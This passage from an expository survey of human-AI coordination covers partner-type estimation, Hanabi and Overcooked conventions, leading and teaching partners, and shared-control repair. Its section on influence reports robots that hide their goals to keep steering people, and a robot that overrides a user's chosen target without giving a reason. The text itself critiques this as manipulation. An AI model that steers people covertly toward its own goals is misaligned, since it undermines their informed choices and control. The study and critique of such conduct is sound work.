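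One safeguard is to check whether even the best-fitting type predicts the partner badly. That would not have helped here, because a player who finds 80% of follow-ups has a 17% chance of finding eight in a row, so the streak was not unusual. The AI needed to see the partner in a different kind of position. The seniors in team chess that failed with a junior whose style differed from Maia's had much the same problem, although they used a single model and never updated it.

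Adding more types helps only if someone thinks of the right ones. A person's skill can vary with the kind of position, the time left and how tired they are, so a set that covered every combination would be very large. People also improve with practice, so an AI that weighs old and new evidence equally will keep expecting a mistake long after the partner has stopped making it.

### Estimating how far an operator thinks ahead

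*Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan, 2026) defines types of operator by how far they reason about the robot. A first-level operator acts as if the robot contributed nothing. The program calculates the robot's best response to that operator, and then the best response of a second-level operator, who expects the robot to behave that way. It repeats these steps up to the fifth level.

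During the task, the robot simulates what would have happened over the last fraction of a second with each of the five operators and compares the results with what it measured. The error $\rho^j_\ell$ is the distance between the predicted and the measured path for operator type $j$ in interval $\ell$, added up over the interval. The robot keeps a running total for each type and converts the totals into probabilities:

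$$R^j_\ell=\lambda R^j_{\ell-1}+\rho^j_\ell,\qquad p^j_\ell=\frac{e^{-\beta R^j_\ell}}{\sum_q e^{-\beta R^q_\ell}}$$

The constant $\beta$ determines how strongly the probabilities respond to errors. When $\beta$ is 1.2, two types with total errors of 1 and 2 have probabilities of 77% and 23%. When the forgetting factor $\lambda$ is below 1, older errors count less, which would suit an operator whose behaviour changes. At $\lambda=1$, the formula is a Bayesian update in which a type's likelihood falls exponentially with its error. Ascencio Trejo and colleagues used $\lambda=1$ throughout, so their experiments did not test forgetting.

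The accuracy of the estimates was measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. On a mathematical test system with a mostly third-level operator, the divergence fell from 0.471 to 0.002 in eight seconds. Estimation was harder on a robot arm with two joints. The true behaviour was 83% third-level, but after a minute the robot gave that level a probability of only 36%, though this was still higher than for any other level.

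The robot then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost over all five types. On the test system, this cost was 40% lower than when the robot responded only to the most likely type, and 27.5% lower than when it averaged the five prepared responses. Most of the reduction came from lower robot effort. The simulated human worked 4% and 8% harder than with these alternatives, respectively, which is odd because an assistant is meant to reduce the human's effort.

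These operators were all simulated, each as a mixture of the five policies in the robot's set. Ascencio Trejo and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot identify behaviour outside that set. The robot and the operator also acted at the same time. If they took turns, the robot would see the operator's actions unmixed with its own, but it would learn about the operator only on the operator's turns.

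### Why practice with a copy fails

Training can also prepare an AI to work with strangers without estimating anything about them during the task. The kitchen game Overcooked became the standard test for this, although its two cooks act simultaneously. According to *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026), Carroll and colleagues showed in 2019 that agents trained with copies of themselves, a method called self-play, fail with human partners.

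Self-play had worked extremely well in chess and Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In a two-player game of this kind, an optimal strategy guarantees its result against any opponent, but a cooperative game offers no such guarantee. If two cooks meet in a narrow corridor, they can pass if both step to their left or both step to their right. A program that practises with a copy of itself settles on one side, and either side works perfectly. Two programs that trained separately may settle on different sides and block each other every time. A habit that works only because the partner shares it is called a convention.

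Carroll and colleagues trained their program using a model of human play. The program first learns to imitate recorded games between people, then learns the best response to that imitation. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) reports that they had only about 16 joint games for each kitchen, and an imitation tends to fail in situations that its examples do not cover.

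Fictitious Co-Play, which Strouse and colleagues introduced in 2021, needs no records of human play. It trains many self-play agents, saves copies of them at several stages of training, and then trains a new agent to cooperate with all the copies. The early copies play badly, so the new agent also gets practice with weak partners. It is hard to know whether any of the copies behave like the people the agent will meet.

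*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) varies the environment during training. A habit that depends on the position of one corridor is useless in a kitchen with a different layout, so agents gain less from learning it.

The original Overcooked also had a weakness as a test, because an agent could fail with a new partner merely because the partner led it into a part of the game it had never seen. Such a failure reflects inexperience more than poor coordination. OvercookedV2 (2025) adds chance events and hides part of the kitchen from each cook. In some of its layouts, partners can do well only if they form a convention while they play. Earlier methods mostly settle on a fixed strategy in training, so they cannot do this.

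### Hints and conventions in Hanabi

Hanabi players, who cannot see their own cards, depend on conventions far more than cooks do. The deck has five colours with cards numbered 1 to 5, and the team has to build each colour in order. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. A hint points out all the cards of one colour or one number in the partner's hand. The maximum score is 25, and the third wrong card ends the game.

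Fukushima and colleagues devised a way to detect whether hints convey more than they literally state. In their example, a player knows from hints that a card is red or blue and is not a 1. Eight unseen cards fit that description, and three of them could be played now, so playing the card should fail five times in eight. But if the partner gives such a hint only when the card is playable, the play will always succeed. Their measure, the convention gap, is the average failure rate expected from the literal information minus the actual failure rate. A nonzero gap over many games indicates that the partner's choices conveyed something extra, but it does not measure how much.

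The gap was 26.2 percentage points in games between people on the website hanab.live, whose community publishes its own conventions, and −0.6 points in simulated games between rule-based programs. The human players also did better than a purely literal player could have. The cards they chose to play failed 5.3% of the time, while the card in their hand that looked safest from the literal information would have failed 15.6% of the time.

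People read meaning into an AI's hints too. Fukushima and colleagues analysed games in which people played with one of three programs. Two of these, Full and Intentional, chose hints by reasoning about what the human should do next, and the third, Outer, did not. Based on the literal information alone, the cards people played had a 38% to 41% risk of failing with each program. They actually failed 34.4% of the time with Outer and 14.4% with the better of the other two. Two very active participants made over half of the human plays, but the contrast with Outer also appeared when the same people played with different programs.

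A positive gap does not prove that the partners shared a convention, because a program that simply hints at playable cards also produces a positive gap. Either way, a person taking turns with an AI will treat its actions as evidence of what they are meant to do, like the chess players who looked for a deeper reason behind Maia's choice of piece.

### Training without private conventions

Self-play agents in Hanabi invent conventions that nobody else knows. One training run might arrive at "a red hint means discard your oldest card", and another might use blue for the same purpose. Other-Play (2020) prevents this by training each agent with a partner for whom the game's five interchangeable colours may be shuffled, so a convention that depends on a particular colour stops working. Someone has to specify which features of the task are interchangeable, and that is much less obvious in a kitchen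 or a software project.

Off-Belief Learning (2021) controls how an agent interprets its partner's past actions. The first-level agent assumes those actions were chosen at random, so it learns almost nothing from a hint beyond the hint's literal content. The second-level agent assumes they were chosen by a first-level agent, and so on. Each level's conventions follow from the level below, so separate training runs should arrive at similar conventions. Fukushima and colleagues found that the convention gap rose from 1.6 points at the first level to 21.7 at the fifth, not far below the gap for human pairs.

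### Scores with human-like partners

Experiments with people are slow and hard to repeat, so Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, trained programs to stand in for human Hanabi players. These proxies first learned to imitate over 100,000 two-player games from hanab.live, then improved through self-play, with a penalty for departing from the imitation. When the proxies played two-player games with themselves, this second stage cut the share of games scoring zero from 11–18% to 0.1% or less. On games they had not trained on, the finished proxies predicted the human's exact action 63% of the time.

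Researchers who enter the challenge can train their agent on 1,858 of the two-player games, and the agent then plays 1,000 games with the proxies. A team that makes three mistakes scores zero.

| Partner of the human proxy, two players | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Another human proxy | 22.76 | 23 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 |
| Best response to an imitation of people | 19.41 | 20 |
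| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with conventions described | 9.91 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, without them | 5.43 | 0 |
| Imitation of people alone | 2.12 | 0 |

The best self-play methods average 24.61 points when paired with copies of themselves, but that score is a poor measure of how well they play with strangers. Other-Play's median is five points above its mean, so it usually cooperates fairly well but sometimes loses everything. A person relying on it would find those losses hard to predict.

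Off-Belief Learning came first without using any human games, but with more human data, the best response to an imitation of human play would probably have beaten it. When Dizdarević and colleagues trained the imitation on the full collection of games, the best response scored 22.59, a gain of more than three points. The proxies had learned from the same collection, so they were unusually similar to the partner the agent had trained with. Still, the gain from better data about the partner is as large as many differences between training methods.

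The language model DeepSeek-R1 led the three-player part of the challenge with 14.62 points, although it played only 100 games and Off-Belief Learning was not entered in that part. *Are LLMs Generalist Hanabi Agents?* tested 17 language models with two to five players. When the prompt spelled out the possible deductions, the strongest averaged more than 15 points, fewer than experienced humans and specially trained agents score.

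Dizdarević and colleagues have not yet tested the proxies against real players. A proxy responds to surprises, because its choices depend on the whole history of the game, but it doesn't get annoyed, lose interest or give up on its partner after repeated bad hints.

### The partner people prefer

In a 2021 Hanabi study, Siu and colleagues compared people's opinions of their AI partners with the teams' scores. They expected a partner trained by reinforcement learning to do better than a rule-based one and to be more popular. According to Fukushima and colleagues, the teams' scores were similar, and people preferred the rule-based partner.

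A partner that follows fixed rules is presumably easier to understand, because the same hint always means the same thing. In a 2019 study, 41% of people thought their teammate was human when it chose hints for what they implied, compared with 24% for a program that chose hints by how much information they carried.

Preferences matter more in alternating control than in a laboratory game with a fixed order of turns. A programmer who dislikes a coding agent's choices can interrupt it or stop giving it turns, and then the agent's skill no longer helps the team. Researchers have begun to measure this side of teamwork separately. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) presents questionnaires on how cooperative a partner seems, developed partly through a Hanabi study.

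### Coding agents that write a partner

Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, found that newer language models largely solve the problem of cooperating with strangers, without a special algorithm. By 2025, many researchers thought that this would need new training algorithms. An early test in 2026 seemed to support this view, because policies that language models had written as programs did badly even in simple games.

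Chirra and colleagues gave a coding agent the rules of a game and asked it to write a program that would cooperate with partners written independently. The agent could run the program with a copy of that program, look at the results and revise it. It had no access to other agents' programs, the simulator's source code or the internet. The researchers then paired programs from six separate runs. The table gives the scores in three OvercookedV2 kitchens, first for a program paired with its copy and then for one paired with a program from another run of the same method.

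| Method | Demonstration kitchen | Grounded coordination | Convention formed during play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 172 / 36 | 154 / −55 | 145 / −81 |
| Other-Play | 149 / 47 | 122 / 4 | 121 / −3 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 22 / 1 | 64 / 46 | 35 / 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 198 / 191 | 138 / 137 | 161 / 155 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 200 / 196 | 134 / 134 | 174 / 172 |

The programs' scores barely fall when they switch to an unfamiliar partner. The drop is larger in a bigger kitchen of the third kind, where Astra's score falls from 214 to 177 and Claude Opus 5's from 209 to 120. Some of the programs take on a role that complements the partner's, or predict how the partner will respond. Memorized solutions are an unlikely explanation, because Astra could not name any of the six layouts when Chirra and colleagues asked.

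Separate runs of one language model share the same training, so they may make the same choices. But the programs also worked with programs from other companies' models. All these models learned from large amounts of human writing, so their choices could also be natural to people. The OvercookedV2 scores cannot confirm this because both cooks in every game were programs.

The Hanabi results come closer to human play. Chirra and colleagues gave the coding agents a written description of the basic conventions from hanab.live. The resulting programs did better than earlier methods when paired with a bot that the Hanabi community built to follow those conventions. They did worse than the strongest methods when paired with their own copies and with each other. The researchers then used the programs to guide self-play training by rewarding an agent for staying close to the actions a program would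 choose. This hybrid scored higher than any other method they compared, with both the community's bot and the human proxies of Dizdarević and colleagues.

The first assumption of ad hoc teamwork is that partners have not agreed on conventions in advance. Stone and colleagues were thinking of robots from different makers that might not share a language. A person and an AI that can read can make coordination easier by taking a minute before the first turn to agree on what certain moves will mean.

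## Following the partner's plan or leading them to a better one

Two partners can understand each other's signals and still want to do the task in different ways. The human's plan may work, but less well than one the AI knows. In the crate example, the operator might be filling the crate from the front, so that later jars have to pass over the ones already there. The controller has calculated that starting at the back would break fewer jars. It can't carry out that plan alone, because the operator takes every other turn, and filling the crate from both ends may work worse than either plan. It can follow the operator's plan, or it can act in a way that gets the operator to switch.

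*Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes a robot that assists a human leader from one that works as an equal partner. The assistant learns what the human prefers and helps with it. The equal partner may guide the human towards something better, on the grounds that an advanced robot can have information the human lacks.

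### Estimating whether the partner will switch

*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot arm that a person steers by joystick towards one of two bottles. The person steers towards the left bottle, but the software rates the right one higher, perhaps because the left one is too heavy. The two do not strictly take turns, because the person pushes the joystick throughout while the software decides at each step whether the arm follows the joystick. The software also overrides the person when it moves the arm against the joystick.

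To predict the person's reaction, the robot uses a bounded-memory adaptation model. It assumes that people judge the robot's plan from its last few actions only, and in the experiment from just the last one. If the robot's plan $m_r$ differs from the human's plan $m_h$, the human's plan at the next step, $m_h'$, has these probabilities:

$$P(m_h'\mid\alpha,m_h,m_r)=\begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if } m_h'=m_r\\ 1-\alpha & \text{if } m_h'=m_h\end{cases}$$

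Here $\alpha$ is the human's adaptability, not the blending weight also written $\alpha$. Someone with an $\alpha$ of 0 never switches to the robot's plan, and someone with an $\alpha$ of 1 switches as soon as they recognize it.

The robot doesn't know $\alpha$ or the human's current plan. It assigns a probability to each combination of one of the two bottles and one of five values of $\alpha$ (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1). After each joystick input, it updates these probabilities using Bayes' rule, as an AI does when inferring its partner's type.

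The joystick can't move the arm unless the software lets it, so a robot rewarded only for getting the better bottle would ignore the human. Nikolaidis and colleagues therefore penalize each step of disagreement, to represent lost trust. They contrast this with a human and a robot carrying a table together. The table doesn't move if they push in opposite directions, so the robot has a reason to give way even without a penalty. Alternating control is more like carrying the table, because both partners' actions change the task and conflicting plans waste turns.

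### When insisting pays

Suppose that switching to the better plan gains $G$, each step of disagreement costs $c$, and the human switches with probability $\alpha$ at each step. The switch then takes $1/\alpha$ steps on average, so insisting until it happens costs $c/\alpha$. Insisting pays when

$$G>\frac{c}{\alpha},\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \alpha>\frac{c}{G}$$

If $G$ is 5 and $c$ is 1, the threshold is 0.2. A partner with an $\alpha$ of 0.5 takes two steps on average, so insisting has a net gain of 3. A partner with an $\alpha$ of 0.1 takes ten, so insisting has a net loss of 5.

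In the bottle experiment, the better bottle was worth 11, the other was worth 10, and each step of open disagreement subtracted 0.32 from the reward, so the threshold for insisting is 0.32. If the robot starts by treating its five values of $\alpha$ as equally likely, their average is 0.5, and it should insist. One refusal rules out the value 1 and makes the low values more likely, which lowers the average to 0.25, so by this simplified calculation the robot should then give way. The real robot can take longer, because joystick inputs are noisy and the human may not yet have recognized which bottle the arm is heading for.

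The threshold does not account for deadlines. An arm reaches one bottle or the other after a limited number of steps, so a slow partner may not switch in time. Trust may also fall faster with each disagreement, so that the tenth reduces it far more than the first. If the partners take turns, the human's moves before switching advance the old plan, and the AI may have to undo them. The formula also treats $G$ as known, but it is only the AI's estimate.

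### The experiment with two bottles

Each of the 51 participants chose which bottle the robot should take first, and the researchers then set the robot to treat the other one as better. The robot always went to the other bottle for one group and always helped with the participant's choice for the second. The third group worked with the adaptive robot. Everyone did the task three times and then rated the robot on a five-point scale.

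Of the 16 people who worked with the adaptive robot, 12 guided it to the other bottle at least once, and 9 (56%) did so on the last trial. Only 2 of the 17 people with the robot that always helped changed their goal, so the adaptive robot's behaviour very probably caused the changes. Teams with the adaptive robot scored significantly higher than teams with the robot that always helped. The robot that ignored its users got the maximum score by design.

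Trust in the adaptive robot averaged 3.94, significantly higher than trust in the robot that ignored its users. The helpful robot had the highest ratings, but its lead over the adaptive one was not statistically significant. Groups of 16 and 17 are too small to rule out a moderate loss of trust. Nikolaidis and colleagues warned only the other two groups that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs, so some of the distrust of the robot that ignored its users may have been surprise.

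### Leading a partner who responds to the last move

In the bottle task, a human either keeps a plan or adopts the robot's. Other partners change gradually, each time doing whatever fits the AI's most recent action. *Leading a Best-Response Teammate in an Ad Hoc Team* (Stone, Kaminka and Rosenschein, 2009) calculates how to lead such a partner with the smallest loss of joint payoff. In each round, two programs, A and B, choose actions simultaneously and receive a joint payoff. B always plays the best response to A's action from the previous round.

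| | B plays b0 | B plays b1 | B plays b2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plays a0 | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| A plays a1 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| A plays a2 | 0 | 33 | 40 |

A and B have settled on a0 and b0, which gives the team 25 a round. The best combination is a2 and b2, but B will not play b2 until it has seen A play a2. If A switches to a2 immediately, the team gets nothing in that round and 40 in every later one. A can also play a1 first. The team then gets 10 in the first round, while B is still playing b0, 33 in the second, when A plays a2 and B responds to a1 with b1, and 40 from then on.

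| Payoff | Stay at a0 | Jump to a2 | Go through a1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 25 | 0 | 10 |
| Round 2 | 25 | 40 | 33 |
| Round 3 | 25 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 75 | 80 | 83 |

After two rounds, the team has scored less with either way of leading than it would have by staying put, so A should leave B alone if the game is about to end. Stone and colleagues assume that the game continues long enough for leading to be worthwhile. They add up how far the team falls short of 40 in each round, including the round before A changes anything. The total is 52 for the gradual path and 55 for the jump.

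The gradual path stops being the best one if B responds to A's last three actions instead of only the last. A then has to repeat each action until B reacts, which makes the intermediate stop expensive. The jump now loses 95 and the path through a1 loses 96. (The paper prints 106 for the path through a1, but it enters the first round's loss as 25 instead of 15.)

A partner who sometimes acts at random can also change which outcome is worth aiming for. In another of their examples, the best target has a payoff of 100 if B cooperates perfectly. If B picks a random action 40% of the time, A does better to aim for a combination with a payoff of 99, because B's mistakes lower the payoff less there. The adapted seniors in team chess face the same choice between a plan that is best if the partner makes no mistakes and one that still works when the partner does.

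Such problems are common in larger games. Stone and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with three actions per player, and 44 of them had a starting point from which jumping immediately was not the best way to lead. With ten actions per player, 928 did. Longer memories make the best path much harder to compute. In 30 seconds, their program could solve games with 60 actions per player if B remembered one action, but only games with 4 actions per player if B remembered five.

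With more than one follower, a leader may be unable to bring the team to the best outcome. *Leading Ad Hoc Agents in Joint Action Settings with Multiple Teammates* (Agmon and Stone, 2012) gives an example in which three players could earn 20 together, but the leader can bring them only to 8. To reach 20, both followers would have to change their actions at once. Neither does, because the payoff would drop to 4 or 6 if only one of them changed.

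All these results assume the leader knows exactly how its partners respond. But a person may see a2 as a mistake and wait for the AI to return to a0.

### Spending a turn on teaching

An AI can also use its turn to show the partner something, even if another action would earn a higher reward. The lever game from research on ad hoc teamwork is an example. Stone and Kraus (2010) work out when the informed player, or teacher, should do this in *To Teach or not to Teach?*.

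Suppose the best lever, which only the teacher can reach, pays 10 on average, and the partner's two levers pay 9 and 5 on average. By bad luck, the partner has seen 6 from the better of its levers and 7 from the worse, so it will pull the worse one next. If the teacher pulls the best lever, their expected total is $10+5=15$. If the teacher pulls the lever that pays 9, there is a better than even chance in this example that the result will lead the partner to pull it too. Their expected total is then more than $9+\tfrac{1}{2}(9+5)=16$.

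Teaching is a waste when the partner is about to pull the better lever anyway. It is also a waste if the partner has yet to try one of its levers, because this partner always tries an unknown lever before returning to a known one. For levers that pay either 1 or 0, with one turn left for each player, Stone and Kraus give a simple condition:

$$p_*-p_1<p_1(p_1-p_2)$$

Here $p_*$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the chances that the best lever and the partner's better and worse levers pay out. The left side is what the teacher gives up. The right side is the chance that the demonstration pays out, times what the partner gains by changing levers. One more payout also has to be enough to change the partner's choice. With chances of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, the teacher gives up 0.10 to gain 0.24 and should teach. If the partner's worse lever paid out half the time, the gain would be only 0.06, and the teacher should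 not teach.

A robot can also teach a person by failing. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath et al., 2017), a person and a robot clear a table over several rounds, and the robot acts first in each. The robot doesn't know where one of the bins is, and may push another bin off the table when it reaches for the nearest bottle. It also can't lift the farthest bottle if the bottle is full of water. The person doesn't know any of this. If the robot deliberately reaches for the nearest bottle in an early round and knocks the bin off the table, the person will probably move the bins next time, but still won't know to empty the farthest bottle.

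In their model, each time the robot acts, the human has some probability of learning the right response to that action, but learns nothing about the robot's other actions. If the robot can tell from the result whether the human has learned, its best policy, once the human has learned to respond to an action, is to repeat the best action the human has learned until the end. If a better action still needed teaching, it would have been worth teaching earlier, when more rounds were left to benefit from it. In an experiment with people, teams performed significantly better when the robot used this model than when it followed policies that assumed the human would adopt its whole plan.

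### Recent studies of influence

Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, trained agents for Overcooked, the kitchen game, to steer their teams without a formula for how the partner responds. They first trained a pool of simulated teams and gave each team $m$ a quality score $S(m)$ between 0 and 1. A second program estimates the probability $p_t(m)$ that the current play comes from team $m$. The quality of the play so far, $h_t$, is the average

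$$Q(h_t)=\sum_m p_t(m)\,S(m)$$

In training, the agent gets a bonus whenever this number rises over the next few steps. Suppose the pool has two teams, with scores of 0.9 and 0.3. If the probability of the better team rises from 20% to 60%, the quality rises from 0.42 to 0.66, and the agent gets a bonus proportional to the increase.

Ten people then played one-on-one with the AI, and another 20 played with it in pairs. Each group used three kitchens, and the steering agent clearly beat both rival agents in one kitchen per group. With one person, it scored 251.4 in a kitchen where the food goes through a long chain of steps, while the rivals scored 217.0 and 173.7. With pairs, it scored 479.1 in a different kitchen, while the rivals scored 435.1 and 423.0. The rivals had learned from different pools of partners, so the gain may not come from the steering alone. All the players acted at the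 same time. People still trusted the AI less than they trusted human teammates.

Influence that works at first may fade as people get to know the machine. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) studied this in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, using a drone whose path repeatedly crossed that of a person carrying blocks. The drone's goal was to get the person to wait. One version always backed off at the same distance, and its users seemed to insist on going first more often as they got used to it, though the trend was not statistically significant. The other version varied the distance so that people could not work out its goal. It spent significantly less time backing off than the first over 25 encounters with each of 11 participants.

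A driving simulator study with 20 participants gave clearer evidence that an AI's influence on people can fade. An autonomous car that assumed people would always react the same way slowed them down at first, but they learned to get around it. A car that modelled how people would adapt kept influencing them through 30 encounters in each of two settings. Participants found this car harder to predict and felt that they changed their own driving more.

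### The manipulation objection

In both experiments, the human and the machine had separate goals. The person in the simulator wanted to get ahead, and the car received more reward for holding them back. Sagheb and colleagues define influence as changing a person's behaviour in a way that helps the robot, so the definition doesn't require the person to benefit. It is fair to call such influence manipulation, at least when the robot maintains it by hiding its goal.

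The lever game is different because the teacher would still influence a partner who understood why the teacher was pulling a worse lever. That partner would learn faster, whereas people who understood the drone would stop waiting for it.

The two-bottle robot is a harder case because, although it shares the user's task, the user has already chosen a bottle, and the robot tries to change that choice through its movements without giving a reason. It also has to be right about which bottle is better. Suppose that switching gains 5 if the AI is right and loses 5 if it is wrong, and that each step of disagreement loses 1. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the average gain from switching is 3, which raises the threshold for $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 0.33. If it is right 60% of the time, the average gain is only 1, and insisting is not worthwhile with any user.

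Nikolaidis and colleagues partly answer this by having their robot give way to a person who insists. But whether it does depends on numbers the designer picks. If the designer removes the penalty, or fixes $\alpha$ at 1 in the robot's model, the robot always goes to its own bottle. The threshold $c/G$ also falls as the estimated gain rises, so the robot persists longest when it rates its plan most highly, whether or not the plan is good.

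Even with the published settings, the robot does not always give way. In the simulations, users with an $\alpha$ of 0 sometimes ended up at the robot's bottle. They first moved straight ahead, and by the time the robot classed them as stubborn, the arm was already close to the robot's bottle. The penalty may contribute to this, because the robot is penalized only for disagreement the human is likely to notice. A move straight ahead, which could lead to either bottle, receives a penalty of 0.16 instead of 0.32.

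The protection also covers only people who resist. People with a high $\alpha$ give way easily, perhaps because they agree, are tired or assume the machine knows best, and the robot leads all of them to its own goal. It also treats a refusal only as evidence of stubbornness. If a user insists on the left bottle because the right one is cracked, the robot lowers its estimate of $\alpha$ but not its estimate of the right bottle's value.

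The experiment could not expose this problem because it defined the better bottle as the one the participant had not chosen. The robot was therefore always right, and nobody had a serious reason to refuse or lost anything by giving in. A stricter test would give some participants information the robot lacks and count how often the robot talks them out of a correct choice.

When the partners share a language, the AI can state its plan and the reason for it before acting. The user can then answer that the right bottle is cracked, which the robot could not have learned from any value of $\alpha$.

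## Repairing the partner's mistakes

Partners who agree on a plan can still make mistakes in carrying it out. In the crate example, suppose the operator lets go of a jar too early and it ends up leaning against the one beside it. The controller could have altered the operator's command before it took effect, by holding the gripper closed until the jar stood upright. It can now undo the action by lifting the jar back out. Or it can leave the jar in the crate and compensate on its next turn, by straightening it or packing the next jar further away.

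The task limits which of these repairs are possible. Software can alter a joystick command before the robot arm moves, but a chess player sees a partner's move only once it is on the board, too late to alter it. A coding agent can undo an edit by restoring the previous version of the file. The AI can compensate for a mistake as long as it has a turn left.

Altering a command is a form of shared control, and most experiments on repair are of this kind.

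### When the AI knows the goal

If the human and the AI want the same result and the AI knows what it is, compensating needs no special rule. The AI doesn't have to decide whether its partner's last action was a mistake. It only has to find the best action for the team from the situation as it now stands. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, give the calculation for a robot that sees the user's input $u$ in state $s$ before choosing its own action $a$:

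$$Q^*(s,u,a)=C(s,u,a)+\mathbb{E}[V^*(s')]$$

This is the earlier formula for the value of an action, with costs in place of rewards, so the robot picks the action with the lowest total cost. No term in the formula represents what the user should have done.

The controller should treat undoing a mistake as one more possible action and compare its expected result with those of the others. If straightening the leaning jar leads to 9 intact jars on average and packing around it leads to 8.7, the controller should straighten it. On the last turn before the lorry leaves, it should probably pack one more jar instead, because the leaning one has little time left to fall. These choices would be the same if the controller had tipped the jar itself.

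The mistake still matters as evidence for the partner model, because an operator who has just dropped a jar may well drop another.

### When a mistake may be deliberate

The operator may have leaned the jar on purpose, to make room for a tall bottle that the controller doesn't know about. Straightening the jar would then spoil a sensible plan. If the operator keeps leaning it and the controller keeps straightening it, each round uses two turns without adding anything to the crate.

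Let $p$ be the probability that the action was deliberate, $G$ the gain from repairing a real mistake and $L$ the loss from "repairing" a deliberate action. The repair is worthwhile when

$$(1-p)\,G>p\,L,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p<\frac{G}{G+L}$$

If a repair gains one jar when it is right and loses two when it is wrong, the controller should make it only if the chance that the operator intended the original action is below one third. If a wrong repair loses less, the controller can act on weaker evidence that the action was a mistake.

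To estimate $p$, the AI needs some idea of what the human is trying to do. Javdani and colleagues infer this from the user's inputs. They assume that the user has one fixed goal $g$ and usually picks actions that reach it cheaply:

$$P(u\mid x,g)=e^{\,V_g(x)-Q_g(x,u)}$$

$V_g(x)$ is the lowest cost of reaching goal $g$ from the current position $x$, and $Q_g(x,u)$ is the cost if the user first does $u$. The best action for a goal is therefore the most probable, and an action's probability falls exponentially as it gets worse for that goal. Bayes' rule then turns these action probabilities into a probability for each goal, as it did for types of partner.

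For example, a robot hand is the same distance from two jars, one ahead to the left and one ahead to the right. The operator pushes the joystick towards the left jar. This is the best action if the goal is the left jar, but if the goal is the right jar, its cost is one unit higher than that of the best action. If both goals were equally likely before the push, the probability that the operator wants the left jar is now $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%. A second push of the same kind raises it to 88%.

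The robot has to leave its own movements out of its estimate of the operator's goal. If it moved left because it predicted that the left jar was the goal, and then counted that movement as evidence, it would become more confident in that prediction without any new input from the operator.

### Betting on one goal or helping with several

Many systems pick the most likely goal and then blend the user's command with a command of their own, using the weighted sum given earlier for shared control. In the version Javdani and colleagues tested as a rival to their own method, the weight depends on a measure of confidence:

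$$\text{conf}=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{d}{D}\right)$$

The AI starts helping when $d$, the distance from the hand to the closest target, falls below $D$. If $D$ is 40 centimetres, a user who starts 50 centimetres away gets no help for the first 10 centimetres. When the hand is 10 centimetres from the target, the confidence is 0.75. If the software uses this number directly as the AI's weight, the AI's command affects the arm three times as much as the user's.

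Waiting to be confident about the goal wastes time when some action would help with every likely goal. Suppose both jars are 40 centimetres ahead of the hand, one 30 centimetres to the left and the other 30 to the right, so each is 50 centimetres away. The hand can move 10 centimetres. The table gives the average distance then remaining to the operator's jar.

| Probability of the left jar | Move straight ahead | Move towards the left jar |
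|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42.4 cm | 44.1 cm |
| 73% | 42.4 cm | 42.2 cm |
| 88% | 42.4 cm | 41.0 cm |

Moving straight ahead is useful before the operator has given any hint. After one push to the left, moving straight ahead and moving left are almost equally useful, and a direction between them is better than either.

Javdani and colleagues make this comparison for any number of goals. Solving the problem exactly is too hard, because the robot would have to consider how every possible future input might change its estimate. They use a shortcut called hindsight optimization, in which the robot assumes it will learn the goal immediately after its next action. It can then work out the cost for each goal separately and average the results:

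$$Q(b,a,u)=\sum_g b(g)\,Q_g(x,a,u)$$

Here $b(g)$ is the current probability of goal $g$. When the hand is directly between two objects, no movement helps with both, and the robot gives little help until the user favours one of them.

A robot that plans as if it will learn the goal anyway never acts just to find out what the user wants. This does little harm with a joystick, since the user is steering all the time. If the two took turns, a long turn based on a poor guess could do a lot of damage. The experiments also simplified each $Q_g$ by assuming that the user would stop giving input and the robot would finish alone, so in effect the robot averaged these solo values over the goals.

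### Faster, but not always more popular

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) reports the first test, which compared this method with blending. Ten people with experience in robotics used joysticks to make a robot arm grasp a canteen, a block and a cup. They finished significantly faster and moved the joysticks less with hindsight optimization than with blending.

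Participants rated how much they would like to use each system on a scale from 1 to 7, giving blending an average of 4.9 and hindsight optimization 4.1. When they chose directly between the two, with 1 for blending and 7 for hindsight optimization, the average was 2.9. Both results favored blending, the simpler system, but neither difference was statistically significant. Participants did, however, feel significantly more in control with blending.

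Their joystick movements suggest a reason. Some who preferred hindsight optimization let the robot do most of the work and gave only small corrections. Those who preferred blending often pushed against the robot's movements, probably because it was approaching the objects in a way they didn't want. This could happen even when the robot had identified the right object.

In a second, harder test, Javdani and colleagues had 23 people steer a robot's fork to one of three bites of food, and analysed the results for 22. The joystick controlled only two directions of movement at a time, so users had to keep switching modes. The fork first had to turn to point downwards, which was most of the work. Blending was little use because, 69% of the time, its predictor's confidence was too low for it to help. Hindsight optimization could turn the fork immediately, because every bite required the fork to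 point downwards.

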